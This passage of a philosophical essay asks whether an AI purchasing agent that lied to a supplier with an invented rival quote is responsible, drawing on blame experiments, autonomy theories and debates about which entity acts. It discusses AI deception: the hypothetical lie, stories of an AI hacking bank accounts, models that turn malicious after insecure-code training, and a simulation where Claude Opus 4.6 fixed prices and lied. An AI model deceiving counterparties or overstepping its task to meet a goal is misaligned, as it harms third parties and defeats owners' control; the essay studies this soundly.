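If holding someone responsible is a practice, researchers can study how people do it. Monroe, Dillon and Malle reported in 2014 that people's judgements of free will and blame depended on whether they thought an agent could choose, and hardly at all on whether they thought it had a soul. This result came well before today's language models, but it suggests that many people would not refuse to blame a machine just because it is a machine.

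Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five experiments with participants recruited online from Britain and the United States. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make money. The system does so by hacking bank accounts, which the user never mentioned. Participants rated how much the AI and the user each caused the losses, and how much each was to blame, on scales from 0 to 100. On average, they gave the AI 80 for causation and 78 for blame, and the user 42 and 45. As in the purchasing agent's story, the machine used a dishonest method to pursue a person's innocent goal.

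About 160 people took part in each of the other experiments. In two of them, Carro and Lagnado varied who chose what, and then swapped the roles of human and machine:

| What happens in the story | Average blame for the human | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
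| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses hacking | 94 | about 25 |

The AI got most of the blame when it had chosen the method, and whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. Participants blamed a human more for the same act. A human who chose to hack got 94, compared with 74 for the AI. A human who merely carried out the order got 87, compared with 47 for the AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less free to disobey.

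In the fourth experiment, the story also included the system's developer, who had either skipped the security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the losses. This lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money, but barely changed their ratings of the AI. People still seem to hold developers responsible when a machine makes the harmful choice, so the public may be less concerned about the responsibility gap than philosophers are.

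Other experiments have had mixed results. According to Carro and Lagnado's review, Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blame the human less than the system in cases involving self-driving cars, and Brailsford and colleagues (2025) found that people tend to give AI systems more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration. Qiao and colleagues (2025) found roughly equal blame in healthcare. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot less than a human or a company for the same decision in farming. Blame evidently depends a good deal on the setting, so the bank-hacking figures may be a poor guide to how people would judge a lie about coffee.

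These studies can show when people blame machines. Carro and Lagnado describe their approach as descriptive. Their participants read that the AI had chosen the hacking itself and, in one version, that it was seeking power. An investigator would have to discover these facts, for example from a log.

The fifth experiment gives a reason not to treat such judgements as a standard of who deserves blame. Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, average blame for the user was 28, compared with 50 in the earlier experiment, where the story presented the AI as a single system. The participants were different people, but the user had given the same instruction in both stories. If people's judgements determined who deserves blame, describing the software in more detail would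 have made the user less guilty. The result may be more useful for predicting what courts will decide, since their ideas of causation often rest on common sense. For example, a lawyer defending the roaster might reduce the blame it receives by describing the purchasing agent as a language model and an email client.

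## What makes an action the machine's own, and whether programming rules it out

Calling the purchasing agent "a language model and an email client" doesn't change whose lie it was, even if a lawyer might win over a jury that way. To settle whose lie it was, an investigator needs an account of what makes an action one's own. Philosophers have developed four main accounts, largely by thinking about humans, including addicts and others whose actions seem to happen in spite of them. Each account requires different evidence, and applying them to the same email can lead to different conclusions.

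### Fitting the agent's own standpoint

Harry Frankfurt's best-known example is an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him, so when he takes the drug, he acts against his own will. A second addict has the same craving and differs only in being glad of it, so when he takes the drug, he is doing what he really wants.

A desire about a desire doesn't obviously represent the man any better than the craving does. He might have a further desire about that one, and so on. Other philosophers have sought an attitude with more authority, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* distinguish three versions of this coherentist approach. Frankfurt's early work relied on higher-order desires, though he later turned to a separate attitude that he called "satisfaction". Gary Watson relies on the judgement that an action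 makes sense in terms of one's values. Michael Bratman emphasises policies, which are standing intentions such as never haggling with friends.

On Frankfurt's version, an investigator has to look for some state of the purchasing agent that backs or opposes its drive for low prices. On Watson's, the investigator has to look for a stable judgement about what is worth doing, which could differ from what the agent is disposed to do. Bratman's version is the easiest to investigate, because a policy should show up in one negotiation after another.

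### Responding to reasons

Someone who grew up in a cult could pass all of these tests, since her desires, values and policies might fit together perfectly. Reath's *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) contrasts accounts that allow an autonomous person to have any values she accepts on her own with accounts that require her to be able to change her values in the light of objective or fully reasonable ones.

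John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a detailed version of the second approach. They hold that people are responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it, which has two conditions. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, applies both to machines.

The first condition is that the mechanism behind the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. The mechanism is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation or an irresistible craving. Roughly, an agent acting through it must recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand, and there must be at least one situation in which a good enough reason would lead the agent, through the same mechanism, to act differently. A human buyer who invents a quote meets this condition if he generally sees why honesty matters and would have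 told the truth if, say, the lie would have ruined the supplier. He needn't have been able to do otherwise in his actual circumstances, so the account is compatible with determinism.

The second condition is that the mechanism must be the agent's own, which it becomes when the agent takes responsibility for it. Children do this as they grow up. They learn from how people treat them that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. If a surgeon replaced someone's way of deliberating last night, that person hasn't yet taken responsibility for the new one.

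Battaglia argues that machines can't properly meet either condition. She treats responsibility as part of a social practice in which people make claims, answer challenges and hold one another to what they have said. In her view, machines produce outputs but don't enter commitments, respond to challenges or change their positions through moral reflection. Language models appear to do some of this. If the supplier asked to see the rival quote, the purchasing agent might well withdraw its claim and apologise. Her point about commitments is stronger. An agent that promises a supplier never to do it again can't keep its promise if it starts the next negotiation with no record of the last one, though a better memory might fix that.

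To apply the first condition, an investigator would have to test how the agent behaves when the reasons for acting change. The second is harder to apply, because the sentence "I take full responsibility" is common in the text that models learn from.

Fischer and Ravizza present their account as a theory of responsibility, and it is debatable how far it is also a theory of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) says that people can govern themselves without being able to appreciate the difference between right and wrong. If so, they could do wrong autonomously without being to blame. However, the entry notes that philosophers who require responsiveness to reasons tend to suggest that someone without it doesn't really govern herself.

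### Kant and the law one gives oneself

The word "autonomy" comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and Immanuel Kant took it almost literally. He called a will autonomous if it is a law to itself, rather than getting its rule from something it happens to want, as in "be honest if you want customers to come back". In his view, an autonomous agent acts on a principle because that principle could be a law for every rational being.

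Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) describes a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own would get him nothing. The false quote fails in the same way, since suppliers would ignore rival offers if every buyer made them up.

This seems to imply that nobody does wrong autonomously, and so nobody is to blame for doing wrong. The usual Kantian answer is that responsibility depends on the capacity to act on the moral law, which the liar had and didn't use. An investigator would then need to show that the purchasing agent could refrain from a profitable lie because lying was wrong, and not just because the roaster had forbidden it or because getting caught would be expensive.

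Kant admits in the *Groundwork* that experience can never establish with complete certainty that even a human being acted purely from duty. A shopkeeper who doesn't overcharge inexperienced customers may only be protecting his trade. Looking into oneself doesn't help, because a hidden impulse of self-love may have been the real cause.

Demanding certainty about motives would therefore rule out human autonomy too, just as demanding proof of other minds would. Kant argued instead that a being that deliberates has to think of itself as free, and that we have to think of every rational being with a will as free too. The question is then whether the purchasing agent is a rational being with a will. Kant's admission is a reason not to demand certainty about a machine's motives, but it isn't evidence that any machine meets a reasonable standard of proof.

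### Choices that nothing determined

Incompatibilists think that an action isn't an agent's own, in the sense responsibility requires, if earlier causes made it inevitable. In the form Susan Wolf describes, an agent's control must be "ultimate", meaning that her self determines her will and nothing outside her determines her self. Libertarians are incompatibilists who think that people sometimes choose freely.

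The purchasing agent can be used to test this view. At each step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the program usually picks one using random numbers. These numbers normally come from a routine that always produces the same series from the same starting value, so the pick is fixed in advance. An engineer could replace the routine with a device that measures radioactive decay, which most physicists regard as truly random. The agent might then have written an honest email from exactly the same record. But it would be odd if plugging in the device made the lie the agent's own.

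Libertarians about free will don't think a random pick at the end of a calculation makes an action the machine's own. They want the undetermined event to be the agent making up its mind, and a random pick doesn't look like that. An investigator would struggle to apply this standard, because nobody knows how to recognise the right kind of event in a brain or a computer.

### Several answers to one email

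Suppose an investigator learns more about the purchasing agent. It keeps notes between negotiations, and before the lie it had written that citing rival offers works well with new suppliers. When asked whether buyers may invent quotes, it reliably answers that they may not. It doesn't invent quotes when it knows that a supplier is close to bankruptcy or that a contract forbids it. Its random numbers come from an ordinary routine.

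| Account | What the investigator has to go on | Was the lie the agent's own? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt's higher-order desires | No sign of any attitude to its drive for low prices | No |
| Watson's values | It condemns invented quotes when asked | No, if the answer expresses its values |
| Bratman's policies | Its notes recommend citing rival offers | Yes, if the notes count as its policy |
| Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control | It responds to some reasons, but has not clearly taken responsibility for how it decides | Not on this evidence |
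| Kant's self-legislation | It spares some suppliers, from motives nobody can establish | Unknown |
| Undetermined choice | Earlier states fixed every word | No |

Watson and Bratman both hold that an action is one's own if it fits one's standpoint, but they give opposite answers here. On Watson's account, the action isn't the agent's own, because the agent resembles the unwilling addict, who does what he condemns. On Bratman's account, it is the agent's own, because the agent resembles a salesman with a settled technique. Both answers could change. Watson's loses its support if the model condemns invented quotes only because people usually do when asked, since its answer then isn't evidence of its values. Bratman's changes if the roaster wrote the notes, because the policy is then the roaster's. An investigator who finds that the agent "acted autonomously" therefore has to say which account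 the finding relies on.

### Goals that came from somebody else

A sceptic can attribute whatever the investigator finds in a machine to the people who made it. Gounaris and Kosteletos set out this objection in terms of the machine's purpose. A machine is always a "machine for" something, and people fixed that purpose before it did anything. It can't put off its task to have a cup of coffee or read a book. On this view, calling it autonomous is only a metaphor.

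A language model fits this description less well than most machines, because the same model can buy coffee, correct homework or write a poem. The roaster gave the purchasing agent its goal, but employers also give their staff goals, and a human buyer who lied to get cheap beans couldn't excuse himself by saying that the roaster had asked for cheap beans. The human buyer could have resigned, though, and it isn't clear what would count as resigning for the agent.

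Gounaris and Kosteletos don't think the objection succeeds either. Parents may have a child to continue the family name or to satisfy their own relatives, so people can be born with a purpose that others chose for them. Religious orders, political youth clubs, military training and ideas about gender roles then give them more. They read Dennett as defending HAL by comparing programming with this kind of formation. If genes and experience don't free people from responsibility, a program shouldn't free HAL. Gounaris and Kosteletos can't say where influence becomes programming, and they concede that until someone finds that threshold, the fact that people gave machines their goals doesn't justify treating humans and machines differently.

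### Hew's chain of rule-suppliers

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2015), Hew tries another way to decide when an action is the machine's own. He starts with a mousetrap, which nobody thinks deserves praise or blame. The people who designed, built and set it supplied the simple rule it follows about pressure on a trigger, so they hold all the responsibility for what it does.

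Suppose a system S got its rules from S′, which got its rules from S″, and so on. There may be many such chains, because a system can get its rules from several places. If every chain reaches a human outside the system after a finite number of steps, S isn't a moral agent, and the humans at the ends of the chains are responsible for it.

A program that learns still doesn't supply its own rules, because a person wrote the part that changes its behavior, and that part stays the same. Hew holds that if people set a neural network's connections by training it, its rules also came from them, though neural networks, which include language models, might one day supply their own. Adding more machines to the chain makes no difference. A mousetrap built by a machine that another machine built is no more responsible than one a person built. A system's rules would be its own only if it rewrote the mechanisms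 that supply them until nothing humans put there was left. By this standard, people, not the purchasing agent, bear all the responsibility for the lie.

Adults would fail Hew's criterion if the chains of suppliers behind their rules ended with their parents. Hew avoids this by proposing that an adult in her right mind is among the suppliers of her own rules, so one of her chains loops back to her forever. That is plausible, since adults do revise their principles, but they do so with abilities they got from genes and upbringing. If a fixed learning procedure from outside disqualifies a machine, it is unclear why an inherited one doesn't disqualify a person. The adult passes partly because the criterion counts only *human* suppliers, which excludes evolution.

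If lightning struck the computer and altered a few of the model's numbers, Hew's criterion, read literally, would no longer exclude the agent, because one of its chains would end in a storm. That wouldn't be enough to make it a moral agent, since Hew offers only a necessary condition, but lightning shouldn't bring it any closer to being one. Hew's rule for assigning responsibility also covers too many people. If the people whose writing taught a language model to bargain count among the suppliers of its rules, everyone whose story about haggling was in its training data shares responsibility for the false quote. Hew leaves open how to divide responsibility among the people at the ends of the chains, but most of these writers shouldn't bear any.

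### Plum, Sally and Ernie

Hew's argument depends on treating human designers differently from genes and environment. Philosophers have tested that difference with stories about manipulation. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) surveys these stories. Most are part of an argument against compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do.

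In the first of Derk Pereboom's four cases, neuroscientists press a button that makes Professor Plum reason selfishly, which they know will lead him to kill White. In the second, they program him in advance. In the third, he grows up in a selfish society that gives him the same tendencies. The fourth is set in an ordinary deterministic world without manipulators. Plum kills White in all four, and each time he meets the conditions for responsibility that compatibilists usually propose, such as responding to reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that affects his responsibility. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that nobody in a deterministic world is.

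The purchasing agent's lying could have originated in ways that roughly match Pereboom's first three cases. A hacker might insert a line into its record just before it writes to the supplier. A developer might train it to bluff. Or it might pick up bluffing from the human negotiations in its training text, as Plum picks up selfishness from his neighbours. If Pereboom is right, these differences don't matter to responsibility. But then the agent's origin doesn't make it less responsible than the roaster, who is no more responsible than Plum if determinism is true.

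Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He argues that an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the ordinary world, so if the cases don't differ, she should keep an open mind about the first case too. This is a "hard-line" reply, one that refuses to accept that the manipulated person isn't responsible. Frankfurt takes the hardest line, saying that the origin of the conditions that led to a choice doesn't affect how autonomous it is. Defenders of "soft-line" replies accept that manipulation excuses at least some victims and look for a difference between those victims and ordinary people. In *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, McKenna calls soft-line replies to Pereboom ill-advised, because someone can usually change the story so that the victim meets whatever new condition is proposed.

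Two cases from Alfred Mele help show what the difference might be. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth until psychologists erase her values while she sleeps and give her those of a killer. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her new values, and acts on it. In the second case, set in a deterministic world, the goddess Diana assembles a zygote knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do a particular thing thirty years later. Many people think that neither Sally nor Ernie is responsible.

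One explanation is that both are subject to somebody else's will. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) examines a family of views built on this idea and their difficulties. The idea would make design by a person worse for responsibility than the influence of genes, since genes have no will. But De Marco and Cyr also describe Natalie, who goes to bed as kind as Sally and wakes up with a killer's values because of a strange electromagnetic storm. If Natalie isn't responsible, a manipulator can't be what excuses her, since she didn't have one. Both she and Sally had their values replaced overnight, with no say in it.

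That doesn't explain Ernie, because Diana finished her work before he had any values to replace. In this respect, a newly trained model resembles Ernie more than Sally. Imagine a second man who grows from an identical zygote that formed by chance. He has the same childhood as Ernie, thinks the same thoughts and does the same thing for the same reasons. It is hard to see why the action would be his own but not Ernie's. Diana's plan gives us somebody else to blame, but it doesn't make the action any less Ernie's. The people who trained the purchasing agent also planned much less than Diana did, since none of them chose this lie or this supplier.

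Adding chance to the stories doesn't make a machine's action its own either. De Marco and Cyr discuss Paru, whose case is like Sally's except that nothing determines whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or pass out. Many people would still excuse her. If manipulation is what undermines ownership, an undetermined choice doesn't restore it.

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä draw on Mele to argue against machine responsibility. They grant, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness and the ability to reflect on its values. But they claim that the robot might still not be responsible, because how it got those capacities also matters. Mele describes pairs of people with the same relevant mental capacities, which one person developed authentically and the other owes to manipulation.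 Only the first is autonomous. In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's history would deprive it of autonomy in the same way.

But when manipulators remake a person, they usually destroy or override something that was hers, whereas building a robot overrides nothing. Hakli and Mäkelä also tell a story that suggests another answer. A soldier's son adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of killing, he begins to have doubts, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They ask whether we can imagine this of a robot. We could if it had all the capacities they grant it. Its later values would then be partly its own work, whoever chose the first ones. An engineered origin therefore seems to count most against a newly built machine, or one that can't revise the values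 it was given.

### Addicts, the indoctrinated and the missing threshold

The missing threshold between influence and programming may be less of a problem than Gounaris and Kosteletos suggest. There is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult, but we can still tell that a toddler is a child and a pensioner is an adult. A more serious problem is that the amount of influence seems to be the wrong thing to measure. Medical school influences its students a great deal, yet it makes them more responsible for their patients. Dennett's test, whether someone can still change their mind in response to reasons, doesn't depend on how strong the influence was.

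The accounts of autonomy also help explain the contrast that Gounaris and Kosteletos draw between addicts, whom people tend to excuse, and victims of indoctrination, whom people blame without regarding them as autonomous. An unwilling addict acts against his own standpoint, while an indoctrinated person acts in line with a standpoint that somebody else gave her. People may be judging responsibility by whether an action fits the person's standpoint, and autonomy by how the person came to have that standpoint. This would be consistent, and Fischer defends such a view. According to De Marco and Cyr, he thinks our intuitions about manipulated people are about their autonomy, which he doesn't consider necessary for responsibility.

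If the purchasing agent condemns false quotes but produces them whenever there is money to save, it is more like the addict. If training has left it with the settled view that bluffing is part of business, it is more like the indoctrinated person, whom people usually do hold responsible. But we blame her partly because we assume she has an ordinary human ability to question what she learned, and someone would have to show that the agent can do this too.

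### Whether training is different

If a programmer had written a rule telling the agent to answer any price above a certain limit by claiming to have a rival offer eight per cent lower, the lie would be the programmer's, and the software would do little more than post it. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* quotes Wolf, who compares a robot and its programmer to a human being and a magician who completely controls that person's thoughts and movements. The comparison fits a rule like this one.

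Nobody wrote a rule telling the purchasing agent to bluff. Its developers chose the training text, the behaviour to reward and the procedure for adjusting the model's numbers, and these together produced the tendency to bluff, perhaps to the developers' surprise. This makes it harder to attribute the lie to them, but it doesn't make the lie the agent's own, because things with no agency also produce results that nobody chose. Training matters because it can produce what the accounts of autonomy require, such as a policy that the agent applies in new situations or a sensitivity to reasons that nobody listed in advance. Hand-written rules could in principle do the same, but programmers have never managed to write enough rules.

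Training also differs from upbringing in a way that counts against calling the machine's actions its own. Parents mostly have to work through what a child already understands and wants, and the child can argue, sulk or refuse. A training procedure changes the model's parameters directly, whether or not the change fits any values it already has. When developers retrain an honest model to bluff, the change looks more like Sally's night with the psychologists than an education. The contrast isn't complete, though, because children also pick up accents, tastes and many prejudices without anyone giving them a reason.

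The roaster can change the agent's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a sentence to its instructions about why suppliers need to be able to trust what buyers tell them. This is closer to persuading someone than retraining is, because the model itself stays the same and any change in the emails has to come from how it responds to that sentence. If the agent also stopped exaggerating the size of its next order, which the sentence didn't mention, that would be some evidence that it had responded to the reason and was not merely following an instruction about quotes.

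## Which entity acted: the model, the character, the running copy or the whole system

Adding a sentence to the instructions changes how the purchasing agent behaves but leaves the model as it was, so the agent and the model can't be the same thing. An action can be a system's own only if there is a definite system for it to belong to, and the false quote has at least five candidates:

| Candidate | What it is in this case | How long it lasts |
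|---|---|---|
| The trained model | The numbers that training produced, which many other businesses also use | Until the developer withdraws it |
| A running copy | The model at work on this one negotiation | Until the negotiation ends |
| The character | The courteous, hard-bargaining buyer who seems to write the emails | As long as the model produces it, perhaps in many conversations |
| The agent | The model together with the roaster's instructions, the notes and the tools | Until the roaster deletes it |
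| The larger unit | The roaster's business, with the agent as one part | As long as the business does |

### Inside one candidate and outside another

The instruction to get good prices comes from outside the model, as a customer's question would, but it is part of the agent. Without it, there would be only a model with an email account and no reason to haggle. So whether the aim behind the lie came from outside depends on which entity acted.

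The role of the notes that recommended citing rival offers also depends on which entity acted. On Bratman's account, an action is the agent's own when it follows from the agent's standing policies, so the notes made the lie the agent's own if they are part of the agent's memory. If the model acted, the notes are only text that the program gave it, and the policy isn't the model's.

Choosing the agent as the entity that acted can obscure the roaster's responsibility, though. If the roaster had written, "Bluff about rival offers whenever it helps," that instruction would also be part of the agent, and the lie would fit the agent's policies even though the roaster had ordered it. Similarly, people who found a company to commit fraud can't excuse themselves by saying that fraud is company policy. An investigator therefore has to ask who wrote the instructions, whichever candidate acted.

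### Plans need something that lasts

Gounaris and Kosteletos note that some accounts of autonomy require long-term plans. Whatever holds such a plan must last as long as the plan does. If the purchasing agent plans to win a supplier's trust in spring and press him for better terms in autumn, the same entity must hold that plan in both seasons.

The model lasts that long, but negotiating doesn't change it, so it contains nothing about this supplier. The running copy has plenty of information about him but ends when the negotiation does. The agent can hold the plan because it keeps notes, and so can the business.

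If the roaster deletes the notes, the plan is gone, although the model is unchanged. The agent might still lie to the next supplier, but that would show it has a lasting disposition to lie, not that the plan survived.

Copying causes a different problem. Suppose the roaster copies the notes and instructions to set up a second agent, and both then write to suppliers. Each has the same record of the lie and an equally good claim to have told it, but they are two agents, so they can't both be the one that told it. This may not matter for planning, since either can carry on the plan, but it matters for blame, because deleting one would leave the other still writing to suppliers.

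It is hard to treat the model as the one that acted, because many running copies share the same numbers, called weights. The same model could lie to the supplier in one copy while telling a student in another that invented quotes are dishonest. A person can be a hypocrite too, but a person's conversations usually affect one another, while those of separate copies may not.

### The thread of a conversation

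Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the things we talk to are at least "quasi-agents" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These are states that fit a system's behaviour, whether or not they are beliefs and desires in the full sense. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his five criteria for the entity that has them. It should:

- really process what we write and produce the replies;
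- persist through the conversation;
- have coherent apparent beliefs and desires;
- have the beliefs and desires it appears to have;
- be a single, unified system.

Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. A virtual instance is a model's processing of one conversation, wherever it happens. He rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. He rejects the hardware because one step of a conversation may run in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip may serve many conversations at once. A single virtual instance is a better candidate than either, but it doesn't cover a whole conversation when the service switches models partway through.

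On this view, the liar is the thread that ran through the negotiation. The next negotiation starts with the agent's notes but not the old conversation, so whether it continues that thread or begins a new one is less clear.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and leaves out phenomenology, the study of experience. That focus may help an investigator, since logs record mechanics.

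The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing persists through these conversations. He argues that each step is a separate event and that only the text connects it to the last. He calls the impression of a lasting companion the "persisting interlocutor illusion".

Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more than text connects the steps. As a model processes each fragment of text, it stores intermediate results that later steps use. In one experiment, Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the new line and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over halfway, it would receive the words but not the stored results, and might choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model probably results in a new mind, so they prefer the virtual instance to the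 thread.

Their reply weakens Birch's argument less than it seems to, because they also explain that when a conversation moves to another server, the same model usually rebuilds the stored results almost identically from the transcript. The text and the model's fixed numbers therefore determine nearly everything that the earlier steps passed on. The remaining dispute is whether rebuilding a state counts as continuing it, a question philosophers also debate about teleporters.

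Within one negotiation, the result of the inbox search could affect the false quote through many internal connections. Only the notes carry over to later negotiations. The agent that writes to the supplier next month is therefore connected to the one that gave the false quote roughly as a new clerk is connected to the previous one by reading the file.

### The liar as a character

Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of a language model as playing roles. On this view, the model can produce a huge range of characters and isn't any of them. In one of their examples, a model playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object but may not have settled on one. If we rerun its final answer from the same point, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

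In the same way, the purchasing agent might have written an honest email from the same record. But the rabbit experiment shows that models sometimes settle on something before they write it, so an investigator would have to find out whether this email followed a plan to deceive.

A lie told in role play can still do harm. When a swindler plays a rich investor, we blame the swindler, because the investor doesn't exist. By the same reasoning, we would blame the model for a lie its character tells. But a swindler has reasons for pretending, and on the role-play view the model may have none.

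*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), published on Anthropic's research blog, gives the character a larger role. A model first learns to predict text, which requires it to represent the people who appear there. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which is what users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, even if it is a mistake to attribute them to the model.

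Marks and colleagues draw some of their evidence from training models to write insecure computer code. Such a model may start saying, in conversations unrelated to code, that it wants to harm people. This doesn't happen if the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code. The code is the same, but writing it on request no longer suggests a malicious character. They compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

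Marks and colleagues also describe a simulated business in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. They ask whether the Assistant was the source of this goal-directed behaviour. The model may have aims of its own and use the Assistant as a mask, or it may resemble an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims itself. They don't know how completely the Assistant's character explains what these systems do, but if it explains the purchasing agent's email, then the Assistant told that lie.

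Characters can also help us decide where one mind stops and another starts. Beckmann and Butlin consider the view that a mind is the stretch of a conversation during which one character is active. On this view, if the purchasing agent changed from a helpful assistant into a ruthless haggler halfway through, the haggler would be a new individual. But the haggler would have access from the start to everything the assistant had worked out. We also usually treat a human as the same person after a change of character. Phineas Gage was a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain, and we usually treat him as one person even though his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

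Beckmann and Butlin also propose that a mind could be the set of mechanisms that produce a character wherever the model runs. The haggler who lied to this supplier would then be working for other businesses at the same time. Retraining the model would change the culprit itself, whereas on the thread view it would only affect later threads, which hadn't lied to anybody. However, the haggler's instances share no memories, so one might believe that a rival quote exists while another believes there is none.

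This proposal requires distinct characters that we can recognise from one conversation to the next. In the main study that Beckmann and Butlin cite, researchers had three models play 275 roles. Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in the models' internal states. That makes the range of characters fairly simple to describe, but it doesn't show that the characters have sharp boundaries between them.

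In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) locate the character in the exchange between the user and the model. They compare this exchange with a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which two people play a queen and a bard. Attributing beliefs to the queen helps us predict the game, but the minds of the two players explain everything more simply. They argue that no such simpler explanation works for conversations with a language model. If so, on a theory like Dennett's, the character has a mind, and it can survive a change of model because it is in the exchange rather than in the model.

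They leave open whether that theory of mind is true. If it is, the buyer the supplier corresponded with was real and told the lie. But the supplier's replies helped keep that buyer in existence, and the buyer may stop existing once the correspondence ends. That makes it hard to see what could later be held responsible for the lie.

### Companies and mixed groups

People say that a company lied, even though a company has no single mind either. Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as anything that represents how things are, is motivated to make them a certain way, and can act to do so. *Artificial agents among us* (Laukyte 2017) applies this definition to machines. The purchasing agent seems to meet it because it has a record of the inbox, an instruction about prices and tools to act with. The model alone has no aim about coffee prices, so the purchasing agent fits the definition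 better than the model does.

A group can also reach a decision that most of its members reject. Suppose a company's three directors agree to use a supplier only if it is both cheap and reliable. One thinks it is cheap but unreliable, another thinks it is reliable but expensive, and the third thinks it is cheap and reliable. A majority considers it cheap and a majority considers it reliable, so the company's rule requires it to use the supplier, although two of the three directors would vote against doing so.

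The false quote could belong to the roaster's business in a similar way. The owner set the aim, the agent wrote the sentence, and perhaps a manager should have read the emails. Together they would form a hybrid agent, a group made up of both people and machines. The business might then have lied even though no person in it wanted to.

List and Pettit consider an agent responsible only if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options morally, and controls which one it takes. Laukyte thinks a machine can show the ability to judge through its behaviour, for example by recognising that several people have a claim on the same resource and treating the possible outcomes accordingly. She argues that machines that meet the conditions for group agents should have similar rights. She notes that List and Pettit seem to reject the comparison, but thinks this is because they had a very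 simple robot in mind.

The comparison works better for agency than for responsibility. A company can judge right and wrong because it contains people who can, but the purchasing agent contains no people. So the business could be responsible for the lie even if the agent alone couldn't be. This is close to Johnson's view that people act through the machines they make and use, except that the business would share the responsibility with those people.

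### What could decide between the candidates

An investigator could keep the instructions and notes and replace the model. If every model told the same lie, the cause would probably be what the roaster had set up. The three models that deceived suppliers in the vending-machine simulation came from different developers, which suggests a similar explanation. But all three had learned from human writing, so they might share a tendency to bluff.

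Testing the character is harder, but a small experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests how to do it. They used a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had come to present itself as conscious. Without changing the text, they altered the stored results from the model's own earlier turns to be more like an ordinary assistant's. They then asked ten times who it was. The unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model".

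That is a preliminary result from one model, but it shows that a character can persist partly through stored states, not only through the text. If a similar change stopped the purchasing agent from bluffing, that would be evidence that the character was the source of the lie. If the character changed and the bluffs continued, the model or the instructions would be more likely sources.

These tests identify causes, and a cause isn't always an agent. For example, disconnecting the email client would also have prevented the lie, but the email client didn't lie. The investigator still needs an account of agency to decide whose act the lie was. It may have been the act of more than one entity, as when an employee lies on orders.

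Which entity we say acted is partly a matter of convention, and different purposes justify different conventions. To compensate the supplier, a court needs a party that he can identify, that still exists at the hearing and that has money. The roaster's business meets these conditions, but the running copy doesn't, because it ended before anyone complained. To prevent another lie, it makes sense to change whichever part caused the first one, whether that is the notes, the instructions or the model. A legislature could also make the agent a legal person and require it to carry insurance, so that the supplier could claim his money from it.

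## How investigators establish whether a person directed the action

Before making the roaster pay, a court would want to know whether anyone at the business had told the agent to lie. Ordinary evidence can answer this question better than it can answer most others about the agent. The relevant records are the standing instructions, any message someone sent the agent that morning, and the log of what the agent received before it wrote to the supplier. An investigator who has all of these can usually find an order if there was one.

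In the best-known real cases, investigators have had much less evidence. They have worked from timestamps, files that an interested party chose to publish, or transcripts that a company let them read.

### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in late January 2026. Within days, accounts there were discussing their own consciousness, preaching a religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete. Media around the world reported that the machines had started this by themselves. Then researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which showed that about 17,000 human accounts were running the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media found that a person could also post directly as any agent.

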